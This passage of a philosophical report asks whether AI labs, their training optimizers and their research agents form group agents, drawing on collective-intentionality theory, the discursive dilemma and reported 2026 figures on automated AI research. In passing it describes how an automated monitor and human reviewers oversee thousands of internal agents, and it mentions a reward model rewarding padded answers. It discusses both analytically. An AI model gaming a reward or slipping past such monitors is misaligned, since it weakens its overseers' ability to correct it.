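*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) makes the most direct case for counting mixtures of people and machines as agents. It proposes a kind of system in which the whole is an agent and the people in it remain agents too, with continuing control over the system's goals. This differs from a multi-agent system, in which only the components are agents. Several trading programs may share market data, for example, while the arrangement as a whole has no goal. It also differs from a "multi-system agent", such as the human body, in which the whole is an agent and the cells are not. In this report's terms, the people in the proposed system would be members and the machines would be parts.

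The paper sets three criteria for such a system.

**Goal alignment** means that the components share a unified set of goals that guides what they do together. They need not share a state of mind. The paper compares expecting a machine to take human values to heart to expecting a calculator to appreciate the beauty of a formula. The alignment comes from specification, in which people state what the machine is to do, and assurance, in which they have ways of making sure it does so.

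In a training run, the score is the specification, and the tests on checkpoints provide some of the assurance. In the case of the padded answers, the alignment fails until the staff correct the score. But the staff do all of this work. A plain optimizer does not share their goal, since it would optimize for the worst answers just as efficiently if someone accidentally reversed the sign of the score.

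The paper also requires a deep integration of human core values with the machine's objectives, and machines that keep to ethical norms and long-term human interests. These are reasonable requirements for an AI system, but they can't be conditions of agency. A well-run gang of forgers is a group agent if anything is, even though its printing press does nothing for long-term human interests. The criterion is useful only if it requires no more than that the components serve one set of goals, good or bad.

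**Functional complementarity** means that the components have different abilities and together do what none could do alone. In the paper's example, an AI system finds patterns in a large number of medical images and a physician understands the patient's circumstances. The optimizer easily meets this condition, since people can't make its adjustments and it can't choose the training data. But a dock worker and a crane meet it just as easily, which is a reason not to give the condition much weight.

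**Stable interactivity** means that the components stay connected and keep recalibrating their goals under uncertain conditions. According to the paper, this depends on reliable behaviour, adaptation to human variability, recovery from errors, and a balance between human input and machine autonomy. In its example of a radiologist working with an AI system, the radiologist learns when the system tends to be wrong, and the system improves through feedback.

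The optimizer does less well here. It ran reliably for weeks at Hugging Face, but the staff did all the recovery work. The optimizer is also easy to confuse with the model. Feedback from people changes the model, which may be quite different after a month, but the optimizer's update rule stays the same.

The paper also offers a stricter test. It distinguishes "weak equivalence", in which human and machine processes run side by side and produce comparable results, from "strong equivalence", in which continuous feedback in both directions joins them into one higher-order process. On this account, only strong equivalence produces a collective agent. The SmolLM3 staff watched their dashboards all month and intervened a handful of times. Feedback ran both ways, but the optimizer and the staff look more like two parallel processes than one.

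### Cognitive bloat

Philosophers call the main objection to such criteria "cognitive bloat". If anything that contributes to the result counts as part of a thinking system, the system has no sensible boundary. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* illustrates this with a scholar who writes a paper with the help of Google and Wikipedia. Both sources contribute a great deal, so her mind would extend to servers she has never seen, a conclusion the paper also treats as absurd.

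Rupert, whom the paper discusses, resists for the further reason that human memory has features notebooks lack. Old memories get in the way of new ones, and people remember material better if they produced it themselves. A new entry in a notebook leaves the earlier entries as they were. Since different laws govern the two, Rupert thinks calling both "memory" creates a category that explains almost nothing.

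The paper replies that an AI system differs from a notebook because people's commands and feedback reshape the system, and its output reshapes what they think. But this doesn't remove the bloat. A search engine can also adjust its rankings to what people click on, and the rankings influence what they read next, so the scholar's servers might still qualify.

The more promising part of the reply distinguishes constitutive contributions, which are part of a process, from instrumental ones, which help it along from outside, as a calculator does. But the paper explains "constitutive" in two ways, and they lead to different conclusions about whether an optimizer's contribution is constitutive.

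In the paper's main argument, a component is constitutive if it is inseparable from the system's computational architecture and indispensable to how the system processes information. An optimizer arguably meets this test, because training can't happen without one. The staff could replace one optimizer with another, but a heart can also be replaced, and it is still a part of the body rather than a tool. In a note, though, the paper says that a constitutive contribution takes part in constructing meaning within a shared framework of norms. An optimizer fails this test because it neither follows nor breaks norms. It isn't clear that any current AI system would pass, because the paper also holds that language models lack semantic understanding.

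The main version of the test has its own problem, because we can't tell whether the optimizer is inseparable from the system until we know what the system is, which is the question in dispute. The optimizer is trivially inseparable from a system defined as the team plus the optimizer, but it is separable from the research team alone, which can spend a month planning without starting a run.

For the optimizer to be a part in the sense defined above, the lab's attitudes have to depend on it. Being indispensable for making a model isn't enough. Looms are indispensable for making cloth, but a mill's belief that demand is falling doesn't depend on them. Similarly, Hugging Face based its belief that SmolLM3 was behind schedule on benchmark scores and old checkpoints, and it had the goal of making a small open model before the run began. The belief was about the optimizer's results, much as a forecaster's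 beliefs are about the weather.

A more difficult case is a lab that uses its own model to decide which documents to keep for training the next one. The model has picked up some standard of quality that nobody wrote down, and the lab now follows it. The lab would not have that standard without the optimizer, but the optimizer finished its work before the sorting began, and the model now applies the standard. We don't count a school as part of a woman, even though it may have formed her judgement. In the same way, it is better here to call the model a part of the system and the optimizer a cause of it. This distinction would be harder to maintain in a lab that trained its models continuously while using them, because the standard would be formed and applied at the same time.

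The constitutive–instrumental distinction is useful, but the paper's statements of it don't settle the optimizer's role. Once we tie the distinction to attitudes, the optimizer counts as a tool in an ordinary training run. One could still include it in the candidate system, but the system's beliefs and goals would be almost the same without it.

### Accounts that require commitment

On several well-known accounts of acting together, an optimizer can't be a member. Bratman requires interlocking intentions, and Gilbert requires a joint commitment. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* summarises Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller as requiring that each participant intend the joint action, believe that the others intend it too, and believe that this is mutually understood. John Searle thinks that "we intend" is a basic attitude which can't be reduced to a set of "I intend" attitudes,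 and that it involves a sense of doing something together.

An optimizer doesn't intend to train a model and has no beliefs about what the staff intend. An engineer may be angry when a training run diverges, but she has no standing to complain that the optimizer broke an agreement.

The paper argues that these accounts make a category mistake because they judge the whole by the intrinsic properties of its components. That seems right about the whole, since a lab might be an agent even though its optimizer intends nothing. But it doesn't show that the optimizer is a member, because membership depends on what the component is like. The paper itself borrows from Gilbert when it turns to norms. It suggests that a hybrid system needs something like a joint commitment if its norms are to bind the group, and that people simply imposing rules on a machine would not be enough. Yet choosing an optimizer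 can fairly be described as imposing a rule on a machine.

Accounts based on commitment can also count too much as joint action. Critics of Bratman say that two people who run into each other at a bank, each there for private gain, could meet his formal conditions without doing anything together. This objection makes no difference for the optimizer, because it doesn't meet even those conditions.

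### AI research agents inside the labs

AI research agents have a much better claim to membership. They can try one approach, see it fail and try another, which probably satisfies Pettit's modest conditions for agency. But an agent can work for a group without being a member of it. For example, a locksmith who changes a company's locks is an agent, but she has no share in what the company believes or wants.

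Two labs published figures in September 2026 on how much such systems do.

Anthropic's figures come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, where no AI is involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from start to finish, given a high-level prompt and human supervision.

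In August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that level would require an AI system to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without human involvement.

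IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then studied how people and AI systems had carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels. Anthropic therefore used Claude to measure how much of its work Claude does. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

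OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this claim on its own measurements. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

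Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, although in June the agents' total effort was still below the humans'. OpenAI sorted the agents' activity into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Use of agents had grown across the phases since January, but they rarely did high-level planning.

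Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost fully on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". A partial exception is the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff.

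METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. Staff told METR that research advanced mainly through people working with AI assistance, and not through fully autonomous contributions. METR did see "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", a remark quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

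Some of the evidence behind these conclusions is weak, and much of the rest is secret. In informal polls, staff estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae notes that METR gave this very little weight, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a company by the same amount. METR also states that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that the details could help others speed up. He also reads METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

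"Leads 26% of the work" and "mainly assists" can both be true, because at AL4 a person still supplies the prompt and supervises. The index also measures how much of the work Claude does, and a lab could hand over a large share of its work while still making every decision about what the work is for.

### Whether a research agent is a member

The figures don't show by themselves that the machines are members. A witness can determine how a trial ends without being on the jury, because she supplies evidence and the jurors decide what to make of it. On OpenAI's description, its agents mostly have a similar role. They run experiments and write them up, and people judge whether to pursue the results.

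The comparison weakens as people judge less. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed activity afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. These are security checks, and the people who assign the tasks supervise the work separately. But nobody can read everything that 30,000 agents write. If an agent reports that a certain data mixture works better and the staff adopt it without looking further, the lab's belief comes from the agent, which is then at least a part of the system that has the belief.

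The automation index is a good example. Anthropic believes that Claude leads 26% of its research, based on thousands of separate judgements by Claude. People chose the scale and decided to publish the result. If the candidate system is the company's staff, Claude was a tool, like a survey instrument. If the candidate is the company with its AI systems, Claude was a part, because the company's belief rests on its ratings. To count as a member, Claude would need something more, such as a recognised say in whether the company should accept the figure.

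The three criteria are not much help with this last step, and complementarity is misleading. Research agents increasingly do the same things as researchers, so they complement researchers less as they improve. Yet two economists with identical training can both be members of a central bank's rate-setting committee.

Pettit's requirement that members knowingly take part is a more serious obstacle. A research agent can state its task, explain how the task fits into a larger plan and change course after a complaint. Whether this is knowing participation or a good imitation depends on one's view of language models, and *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* treats it as imitation. On List's more permissive view, having states that play the right role may be enough.

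Even a theorist who accepts machines as members has to say what counts as one member. The 30,000 agents at Anthropic could be 30,000 members, or only a few, if each member is a model running in many places. An agent may finish its task within hours and leave only files behind. If the next agent learns of a commitment only from those files, it is odd to say that it made the commitment, though a club's new treasurer is bound by existing contracts in roughly this way. The number of members matters when counting opinions, because ten copies of one model that agree about an experiment are closer to one opinion than to ten.

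For the labs of autumn 2026, the most defensible view is that the people are members, the optimizer is a tool, and the research agents are tools on closely directed tasks and parts where the lab relies on their findings. It would become hard to deny that the agents were members if a lab's procedures gave them a standing say in what to investigate or whether to release a model, and if the lab's goals then shifted in response to their proposals.

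## Finding beliefs and goals that belong to the whole

A newspaper report that a lab "believes" its next model is safe could mean that the chief executive thinks so, that most of the staff do, or that the lab is going ahead on that assumption whatever anyone there thinks. Only the last would be a belief of the lab as an agent.

List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* names such distinctions. An aggregate attitude is a summary of what individuals think, such as the result of an opinion poll. It depends on the rule for summarising, since the mean and median of the same answers may differ. Nobody in the group has to act on it. The productivity estimate from Anthropic's informal staff polls was an aggregate attitude.

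An attitude is common when every member holds it, believes the others hold it, believes the others believe this, and so on. Common attitudes help people coordinate. Four engineers will more readily stay up with a failing run if each knows the others are staying too. People can also be wrong about which attitudes they share. List cites research in which university students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were themselves. A lab's staff could similarly keep working towards a launch date that each privately thinks is hopeless.

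A corporate attitude belongs to the group as an agent, and most members may know nothing about it. In List's example, a state acts on what its intelligence services have learned, although most citizens have never thought about it. If a lab is an agent, its beliefs and goals are corporate attitudes.

### A test for group-level states

Defining corporate attitudes as the attitudes of group agents seems circular, because group agents are groups that have corporate attitudes. List avoids this by defining beliefs and goals functionally, so that any state that functions as a belief or a goal is one. In an organisation, such states can be "configurations of individual members, processes, and so on". We can therefore look for these states before deciding whether the lab is an agent.

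Together with the example of the tennis club, which outlasts its committees, this suggests three questions to ask about any candidate:

1. Does it guide what the system does next, so that the system would act differently if the state were different?
2. Would it go on doing so after a change of staff?
3. Would it go on doing so if the person in charge, or most of the people, disagreed with it?

A group-level belief may well match what most of the staff think, as long as it doesn't depend on their agreement. Suppose a lab buys GPUs according to a forecast and drops the forecast the day its chief scientist loses faith in it. Then the forecast was hers. If she first has to persuade a planning group, and the lab goes on buying by the old forecast in the meantime, the forecast has a better claim to be the lab's. (No state could pass if the staff simply refused to act on it. A club's rules wouldn't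 survive that either.)

### Candidates in a lab

The table below applies the idea to an imaginary but fairly ordinary lab. A scaling forecast estimates how good a large model will be, based on the trend across smaller ones. The loss is the prediction error that the optimizer reduces, and the reward is the reward model's score. A model specification is a document describing how the lab wants its model to behave.

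| Candidate | What it registers or demands | What it moves | Who or what can revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | | | |
| Evaluation result | How a checkpoint did on a set of tests | The decision to continue, stop or go back | A repeat of the test, or staff who find a fault in it |
| Scaling forecast | How good a larger model is likely to be | GPU orders, the size of the next model, the budget | The planning group, after new small runs |
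| Documented diagnosis | Why an earlier run went wrong | Training code and checklists for later runs | An engineer with contrary evidence |
| **Goals** | | | |
| Loss | Smaller errors of prediction | The optimizer's adjustments | The staff who design the run |
| Reward | Higher scores from the reward model | The optimizer's adjustments in later training | Staff, through new comparisons or penalties |
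| Written model specification | Certain behaviour from the model | Instructions to the people comparing answers, and the choice of tests | The team in charge of the document |
| Release criteria | Test results within set limits | The launch date, and repairs to a model that fails | The release board |

An evaluation result that nobody opens is merely a representation, in Hutchins's sense. At Hugging Face, the benchmark scores did guide action, and staff threw away a trillion tokens of training because of them. A single score may matter for only two days, so it is harder to ask whether it would survive a change of staff. A fairer question is whether a different team on duty that week would have acted on it the same way.

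The diagnosis from the same run is a better candidate for a lasting belief. The corrected line of code, which stops pairs of GPUs from sharing a random seed, would keep working even if everyone who remembered the reason for it left. But the line alone is closer to a habit than a belief, and a newcomer tidying the code might delete it. With a written explanation, the newcomer could also apply the diagnosis elsewhere, for instance by checking for shared seeds in a program that prepares data. The more uses the diagnosis has beyond the original repair, the more it resembles a belief.

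The optimizer reduces loss or increases reward no matter who is on staff, but in an ordinary run it is a tool, and its target need not be the lab's goal. Staff who correct a reward model that favours padded answers are treating the score as a means to the answers they want, and they drop it once it stops producing them. The case for counting reward as the lab's goal would be stronger if the lab kept raising it after everyone could see that the answers were getting worse, perhaps because each team's budget depended on the number.

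A lab may publish a model specification without using it to make decisions. One way to check is to find a case where two testers disagreed about whether the model should have refused a question, then see whether they consulted the specification and whether their conclusion changed the training.

Release criteria are probably the best candidate for a goal that belongs to the whole, because they fit the definition of a motivational state almost exactly. They specify what the model should be like, and the lab reworks a model that falls short. But they fail the test if one vice-president waives them whenever a launch is late, because her wish to launch is then what moves the lab. A single waiver with recorded reasons is much weaker evidence against them.

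The whole can have a goal regardless of whether the criteria ultimately serve safety, revenue or the lab's reputation, just as a woman searching for her keys has a goal regardless of where she plans to drive.

### When an artefact settles what a group believes

List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes and actions depend on its members' contributions. Philosophers call this supervenience. It means that two groups whose members contributed in exactly the same ways could not have different attitudes. For List and Pettit, these contributions are mainly the members' own attitudes, but they can also include their actions.

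The theory of hybrid collective intentionality rejects this restriction. "Intentionality" means having states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires, and a collective's intentionality is "hybrid" when machines or other non-human things help determine what the collective believes or wants. One of the theory's examples is an electricity company that deals with its customers mainly through an automated system that tracks their usage and balances. To find out what the company believes about a customer's balance, we have to look at the system, because no employee has an opinion about it.

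Suppose a company's billing system records that a customer owes £60. The system sends her a reminder and later adds a charge. If the record instead showed a credit of £40, and every employee's mind were the same, the system would send no reminder, and a clerk who looked her up when she telephoned would offer a refund. The company would treat her just as it would if it had a different belief, even though no member thought anything different until the clerk looked at the screen. The billing system is therefore part of the company, though not a member.

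People outside the group can make a similar difference. The philosopher Brian Epstein gives the example of the board that sets subway fares in Boston, which can make decisions only after its parliamentarian, who is not a board member, has gavelled it into session. If he hasn't done so and the members don't know this, they can all agree to raise fares without the board having made a decision.

A theory this permissive needs a way to decide which states of the parts are evidence of what the whole believes or wants. An airline's aircraft buyer may have firm opinions about breakfast cereal, but they aren't evidence that the airline has any, whereas the opinions of its head of catering might be. If Uber installed sensors that pinged when it rained, so that it could raise its prices, a ping would be evidence that Uber believed it was raining, even though the sensors have no beliefs.

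The theory builds on the work of the philosopher David Lewis. It uses an imaginary interpreter who knows every physical fact about the organisation and its surroundings. The interpreter tries out different accounts of how information flows through the organisation, each of which treats certain events as the organisation's evidence and others as its choices. For each account, the interpreter works out which beliefs (probabilities) and desires (values placed on outcomes) would make those choices reasonable given that evidence. Other things being equal, the best account is the one on which the organisation is most rational.

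This seems a good way to find the beliefs of something we already take to be an agent, but it helps less in deciding whether a lab is an agent at all. An interpreter who can choose states from anywhere to make the whole look rational could succeed even when the whole is quite muddled. The questions about staff changes and disagreement are useful partly because we can answer them without trying to make the whole look rational.

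### An automated threshold

A lab could have the billing-system kind of belief about its own model. Suppose a lab tests every checkpoint on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry, and a program labels the checkpoint "restricted" if it gets at least 160 right. One Saturday night, a checkpoint gets 163. While everyone is asleep, the program labels it, the storage system blocks outside contractors from accessing it, and the scheduling software cancels Monday's customer demonstration.

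On Monday the lab's chemists read the answers. Most of the chemists conclude that the wording of a dozen questions gave the answers away, and that the model has no dangerous knowledge. But the lab's rules require a second round of tests, which takes nine days, before anyone can remove the label. Until then the security staff guard the checkpoint, and the product team makes no plans for it.

The lab acts on the label even though most of the relevant experts disagree with it, and would have done the same with a different team on duty. If the threshold had been 165, the lab would have treated the model as safe, even with the same people holding the same opinions about chemistry.

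A defender of List and Pettit could reply that somebody chose the threshold. List includes "non-attitudinal contributions by the individuals" among the things on which a group's attitudes depend, and setting a number in a program is one of those. This reply works well enough if a committee picked 160. It is less convincing if the program recalculates the threshold every month from earlier models' scores, so that nobody chose 160 or even knows it is the current figure. People did install the program, but if that is enough, the claim that a group's attitudes depend on its members' contributions is no longer very informative.

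It is also unclear whether the lab *believes* that the model is dangerous. The label may be a precaution, like a careful shooter's habit of treating every gun as loaded, even one she knows is empty. Some philosophers prefer to say that groups accept claims instead of believing them. One way to tell the difference is to look at how much of the lab's behavior depends on the assumption. If the label affects only the locks, it is a precaution. If the lab also reports the danger to its insurer, moves researchers onto the problem and revises its forecast for the next model, the label has most of the effects of a belief.

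### Whether these are only people following rules

Anthony Quinton, whom List quotes, thought that talk of group beliefs was plainly metaphorical. For him, saying that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law just means that all or most industrial workers are. This is a fair account of aggregate attitudes, but it is wrong about the restricted checkpoint, because most of the chemists believe the opposite of what the lab is acting on.

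The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues more carefully that organisations act through proxies. His main example is a spokesperson. When she reads out a statement, the company has announced something, although nobody else has spoken. Ludwig explains this without adding any agent besides the people, even though the announcement can look like the act of one. The members together maintain the rules that give her the role, and under those rules her words, in the right circumstances, count as the company's announcement. Her act therefore expresses the agency of all of them.

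We can explain the label in the same way. The staff follow a rule that a score of 160 makes a checkpoint restricted, much as footballers stop when the referee blows the whistle, whether or not they think there was a foul. The chemists believe that the model is harmless and that it is restricted, and these beliefs don't conflict. On this account, the lab's supposed belief consists only of individuals' beliefs and the rules they follow. Giere, who would keep the word "believe" for people, could accept this description.

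List and Pettit reply that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes taken together, which List calls holistic supervenience. The group's view on one question depends on members' views across a set of connected questions, along with other things they contribute, and is not in general a function of their views on that question alone. One reason is that majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another, so a group that wants a consistent position sometimes has to overrule a majority.

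Suppose that under a lab's rules, a model is ready for release if the security team finds it safe from theft, the evaluation team finds it reliable and the finance team finds it affordable to run. We could ask every employee whether the model is ready and still not learn the lab's view. We would have to ask each team about its own question and know the rule for combining the answers. List compares this to the relation between the mind and the brain. On a widely held view, the state of someone's neurons fixes what she believes, but we can't translate her beliefs into neural states one at a time.

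The reply refutes Quinton, but Ludwig can accept nearly all of it. He doesn't need each of the lab's beliefs to match a belief of its members. He can explain what the lab does by its members' attitudes taken together, along with the rules, and still conclude that only the people act.

In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) rejects three ways of explaining group agents away: as metaphors, as a way of talking about agency that really belongs to particular individuals, and as something social theory can do without. Holism is a good argument against the view that group agents are metaphors. It has less force against the view that only the individuals are real agents, because a group that depends holistically on individuals still depends on them.

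The claim that theory can do without group agents is easier to test with the label. Predicting what the lab will do with the checkpoint over the nine days requires knowing the label and the rules, and the chemists' opinion of the model is a distraction. Ludwig can make the same prediction, since the rules are on his list too, but his explanation then makes almost no use of what anyone believes about the model. That makes the group-level description slightly more convenient, but it doesn't show that there is an agent that holds the belief.

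Cases involving outside proxies don't settle the matter either. Suppose a company keeps a law firm on retainer, and the firm takes a position on its behalf that is too technical for anyone at the company to understand. Defenders of hybrid collective intentionality count this against List and Pettit, because the company has taken a stance and no member has the corresponding attitude. But Ludwig's approach can account for the stance, since the company authorised the firm. The same two explanations would be available if a lab adopted an outside tester's verdict without reading the report.

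### Whether the conditions are too easy to meet

Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, calls List and Pettit's conception of agency "mechanistic" and says that AI systems seem to satisfy it easily. A language model's parameters, and the values it computes from a prompt, could be its representational states. The prompt and the later stages of training could supply its motivational states, and producing text could be its way of acting. A robot arm with the task of moving a bowl to the sink would also qualify. Dai is criticizing research that treats AI systems as moral agents, but the same worry applies to labs. If a robot arm qualifies as an agent, and List himself is willing to admit thermostats as trivial cases, then showing that a lab with a thousand employees qualifies tells us little.

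Dai contrasts this conception with that of the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom things have to *matter* to an agent. Taylor distinguishes original purposes from derivative ones, such as a computer's. A computer calculates the payroll only because people use it for that, and if somebody ran the same program to calculate pi, it would be calculating pi. Humans, on Taylor's account, have purposes of their own and also judge them. For example, someone may refuse to do something cowardly because she wants to be courageous. Dai calls this "volitional" agency and argues that AI systems don't have it.

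Most labs would probably fail Taylor's test too. Their release criteria come from the people who wrote them, and it is hard to see how anything could matter to a lab beyond what matters to those people. An organisation's purposes do depend less on a user than a payroll program's do. A charity founded to fight one disease may turn to another once there is a vaccine, although its founders never intended this, but somebody still has to care about the second disease. A reader who agrees with Taylor can reasonably conclude that no lab is an agent, however its pipeline works.

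For anyone who accepts the functional definition, the objection that it attributes beliefs too easily is partly right. The "restricted" label passes all three questions, but by itself it is not much better an example of a belief than a thermostat's reading. One rule connects one score to a fixed set of responses, so Bennett's complaint applies, and calling the label a belief adds nothing we couldn't learn by reading the program. The label becomes more interesting when it combines with other states to produce behavior that no single rule covers. Suppose the lab also has the goal of keeping the customer whose demonstration it cancelled, so it offers her an older model that has passed the chemistry test. To explain the offer, we need to know how the belief that the new model is dangerous combines with the goal of keeping the customer.

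The low standard also matters less because meeting it establishes so little. List states that his definition does not address the moral standing of whatever meets it, and Dai mainly objects to people who infer moral agency from agency in this thin sense. List also puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a group is an agent, whereas we presume that human beings are agents and give up that presumption only in extreme cases.

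Dai prefers to treat an AI system as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims contend over what it should be like. This plausibly describes many model specifications. The safety team may have wanted one clause and the sales team another, and the final text is a compromise. It can guide everyone's conduct for years even if nobody wants all of it. We learn more when a case comes up that the text doesn't cover. If the teams resume their dispute, the specification was a bargain between them. If they instead extend it based on its purpose, regardless of which team benefits, the lab has something closer to a goal of its own.

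## Checking that the system's judgements hold together

A lab can have beliefs that guide its conduct and outlast its staff but still contradict one another. For example, when a group settles connected questions by majority vote, it can end up with a set of judgements that none of its members would accept, even if each member reasons without error.

### Three reviewers and a contradiction

Suppose a lab has tested how reliably a new model refuses dangerous requests, and the model scored 83%. Under its rules, the lab releases the model if the evaluation is valid and the score clears the bar of 80%, and otherwise it doesn't. Ana thinks both conditions are met. Ben thinks the evaluation is valid, but it had so few questions that he thinks the true figure could easily be below 80%, so he won't say that the model has cleared the bar. Carla accepts that the score clears the bar, but she has found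 some of the test questions in the training data and concludes that the evaluation isn't valid.

| Reviewer | The evaluation is valid | The score clears the bar | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each reviewer's own answers are consistent. The lab accepts both conditions for release but refuses to release. The product team can now quote two of the board's decisions in favour of a launch, and the safety team can quote the third against it.

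Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) takes an example from Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires both a valid contract and a breach. They split as Ana, Ben and Carla do. The court finds the defendant not liable if it counts the judges' votes on liability, but liable if it counts their votes on the two conditions. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' votes on every question or keep its views consistent, but it can't always do both.

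With three conditions, majority votes on the conditions can conflict with a unanimous vote on the conclusion. In another of their examples, the employees who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers doubts a different condition, so every condition has majority support, but all three vote against giving up the pay rise.

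The votes may also be months apart. A political party might promise in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then have to decide in September whether to cut other spending, with both promises on record. Labs seem especially prone to this version of the problem. If the evaluation team approves a test in March and a different group decides on the release in June, there may be nobody who considers both decisions together.

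### The same vote with an automated grader

An automated grader could replace Carla. This program would search the training data for the test questions and compare the score with 80. It would find the leaked questions, so it would return "no" on validity, "yes" on the score and, by the lab's rule, "no" on release. The table and the contradiction would stay the same, because a majority count doesn't depend on who or what supplied the votes.

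Ben might change Carla's mind by showing her that the leaked questions were too few to matter, but he can't persuade the grader. To change its verdict, someone would have to edit its definition of a leak, and whoever has permission to do that in effect has a second vote on the board.

If a grader built on a language model answers the three questions in separate runs, it might reject the evaluation and still approve the release. Its ballot would then contradict itself even before being combined with any others. A person filling in one form would probably notice the contradiction, so a lab with such a grader needs to check individual ballots as well as the totals.

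### The impossibility theorem

Requiring a two-thirds majority, or unanimity, doesn't solve the problem, and List and Pettit prove that no similar procedure can. Their theorem covers any procedure that takes each member's judgements on a set of connected propositions and returns a set of judgements for the group. The propositions must include two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial that both are true. For any group of two or more, no such procedure can satisfy all six of the following conditions.

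| Condition | What it requires | How a release board could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of votes that rational members could cast | It works only when the reviewers more or less agree |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members swap ballots | The safety director's vote counts double |
| Systematicity | The group's view of a proposition depends only on the members' votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition | The board votes on the conditions but deduces the release decision from them |
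| Completeness | The group accepts each proposition or its denial | The board leaves the validity of the test undecided |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both a proposition and its denial | The board records the test as valid and as invalid |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts | The board accepts both conditions but not their consequence |

The proof begins with anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that whether the board accepts a proposition can depend only on how many votes it gets. On the release board, "the evaluation is valid" has two votes, "the score clears the bar" has two, and "these are not both true" also has two, from Ben and Carla. The board must therefore accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because the third denies that the first two are both true. If it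 accepts none, completeness requires it to accept the denial of the third, which is that the first two are both true. Deductive closure then requires it to accept that the evaluation is valid, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none of the three.

The argument extends to any larger board with an odd number of members. Adding two reviewers, one who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both, adds one vote for and one vote against each of the three propositions, so the majorities stay the same. On a board with an even number of members, half might believe that both conditions are true and half that they are not both true. These two claims have equal support, so the board must accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

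The theorem shows only that every such procedure fails for some combination of votes. A board that votes separately on every question might go for years without such a combination arising. List and Pettit also admit that systematicity is a demanding condition, and most practical ways to avoid the problem drop it.

### The ways out and what they cost

The simplest solution is to decide the premises first. The board votes only on the two conditions, then applies the rule to the results to decide whether to release the model. In this case, it releases the model. The board's views are now consistent, but two of its three members opposed the release. If the lab had three conditions and each reviewer doubted a different one, as in the case of the pay rise, the lab would release a model that every reviewer wanted to hold back, which is alarming in a safety procedure. The problem is worse if the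 reviewers are specialists. If only Carla has searched the training data, two people who haven't searched it can outvote her on validity.

Deciding the premises first also gives Ben a reason to misreport his view. He opposes the release and can see that it will go ahead if he votes honestly. If he votes that the test is invalid, though he thinks it is valid, validity fails by two votes to one and the model isn't released. The lab then records that its test is invalid, although two of the three reviewers think it is valid, and may spend a month building a new one. Moen's objection to treating groups as agents rests on cases like this.

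A more general method is to put all the questions in a fixed order of priority. The board takes them one at a time and follows the majority on each, unless its earlier answers already imply an answer.

| Order of the questions | Decided by vote | What the board must then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Validity, score, release | The test is valid and the score clears the bar | Release the model |
| Validity, release, score | The test is valid and the model stays in | The score does not clear the bar |
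| Score, release, validity | The score clears the bar and the model stays in | The test is not valid |

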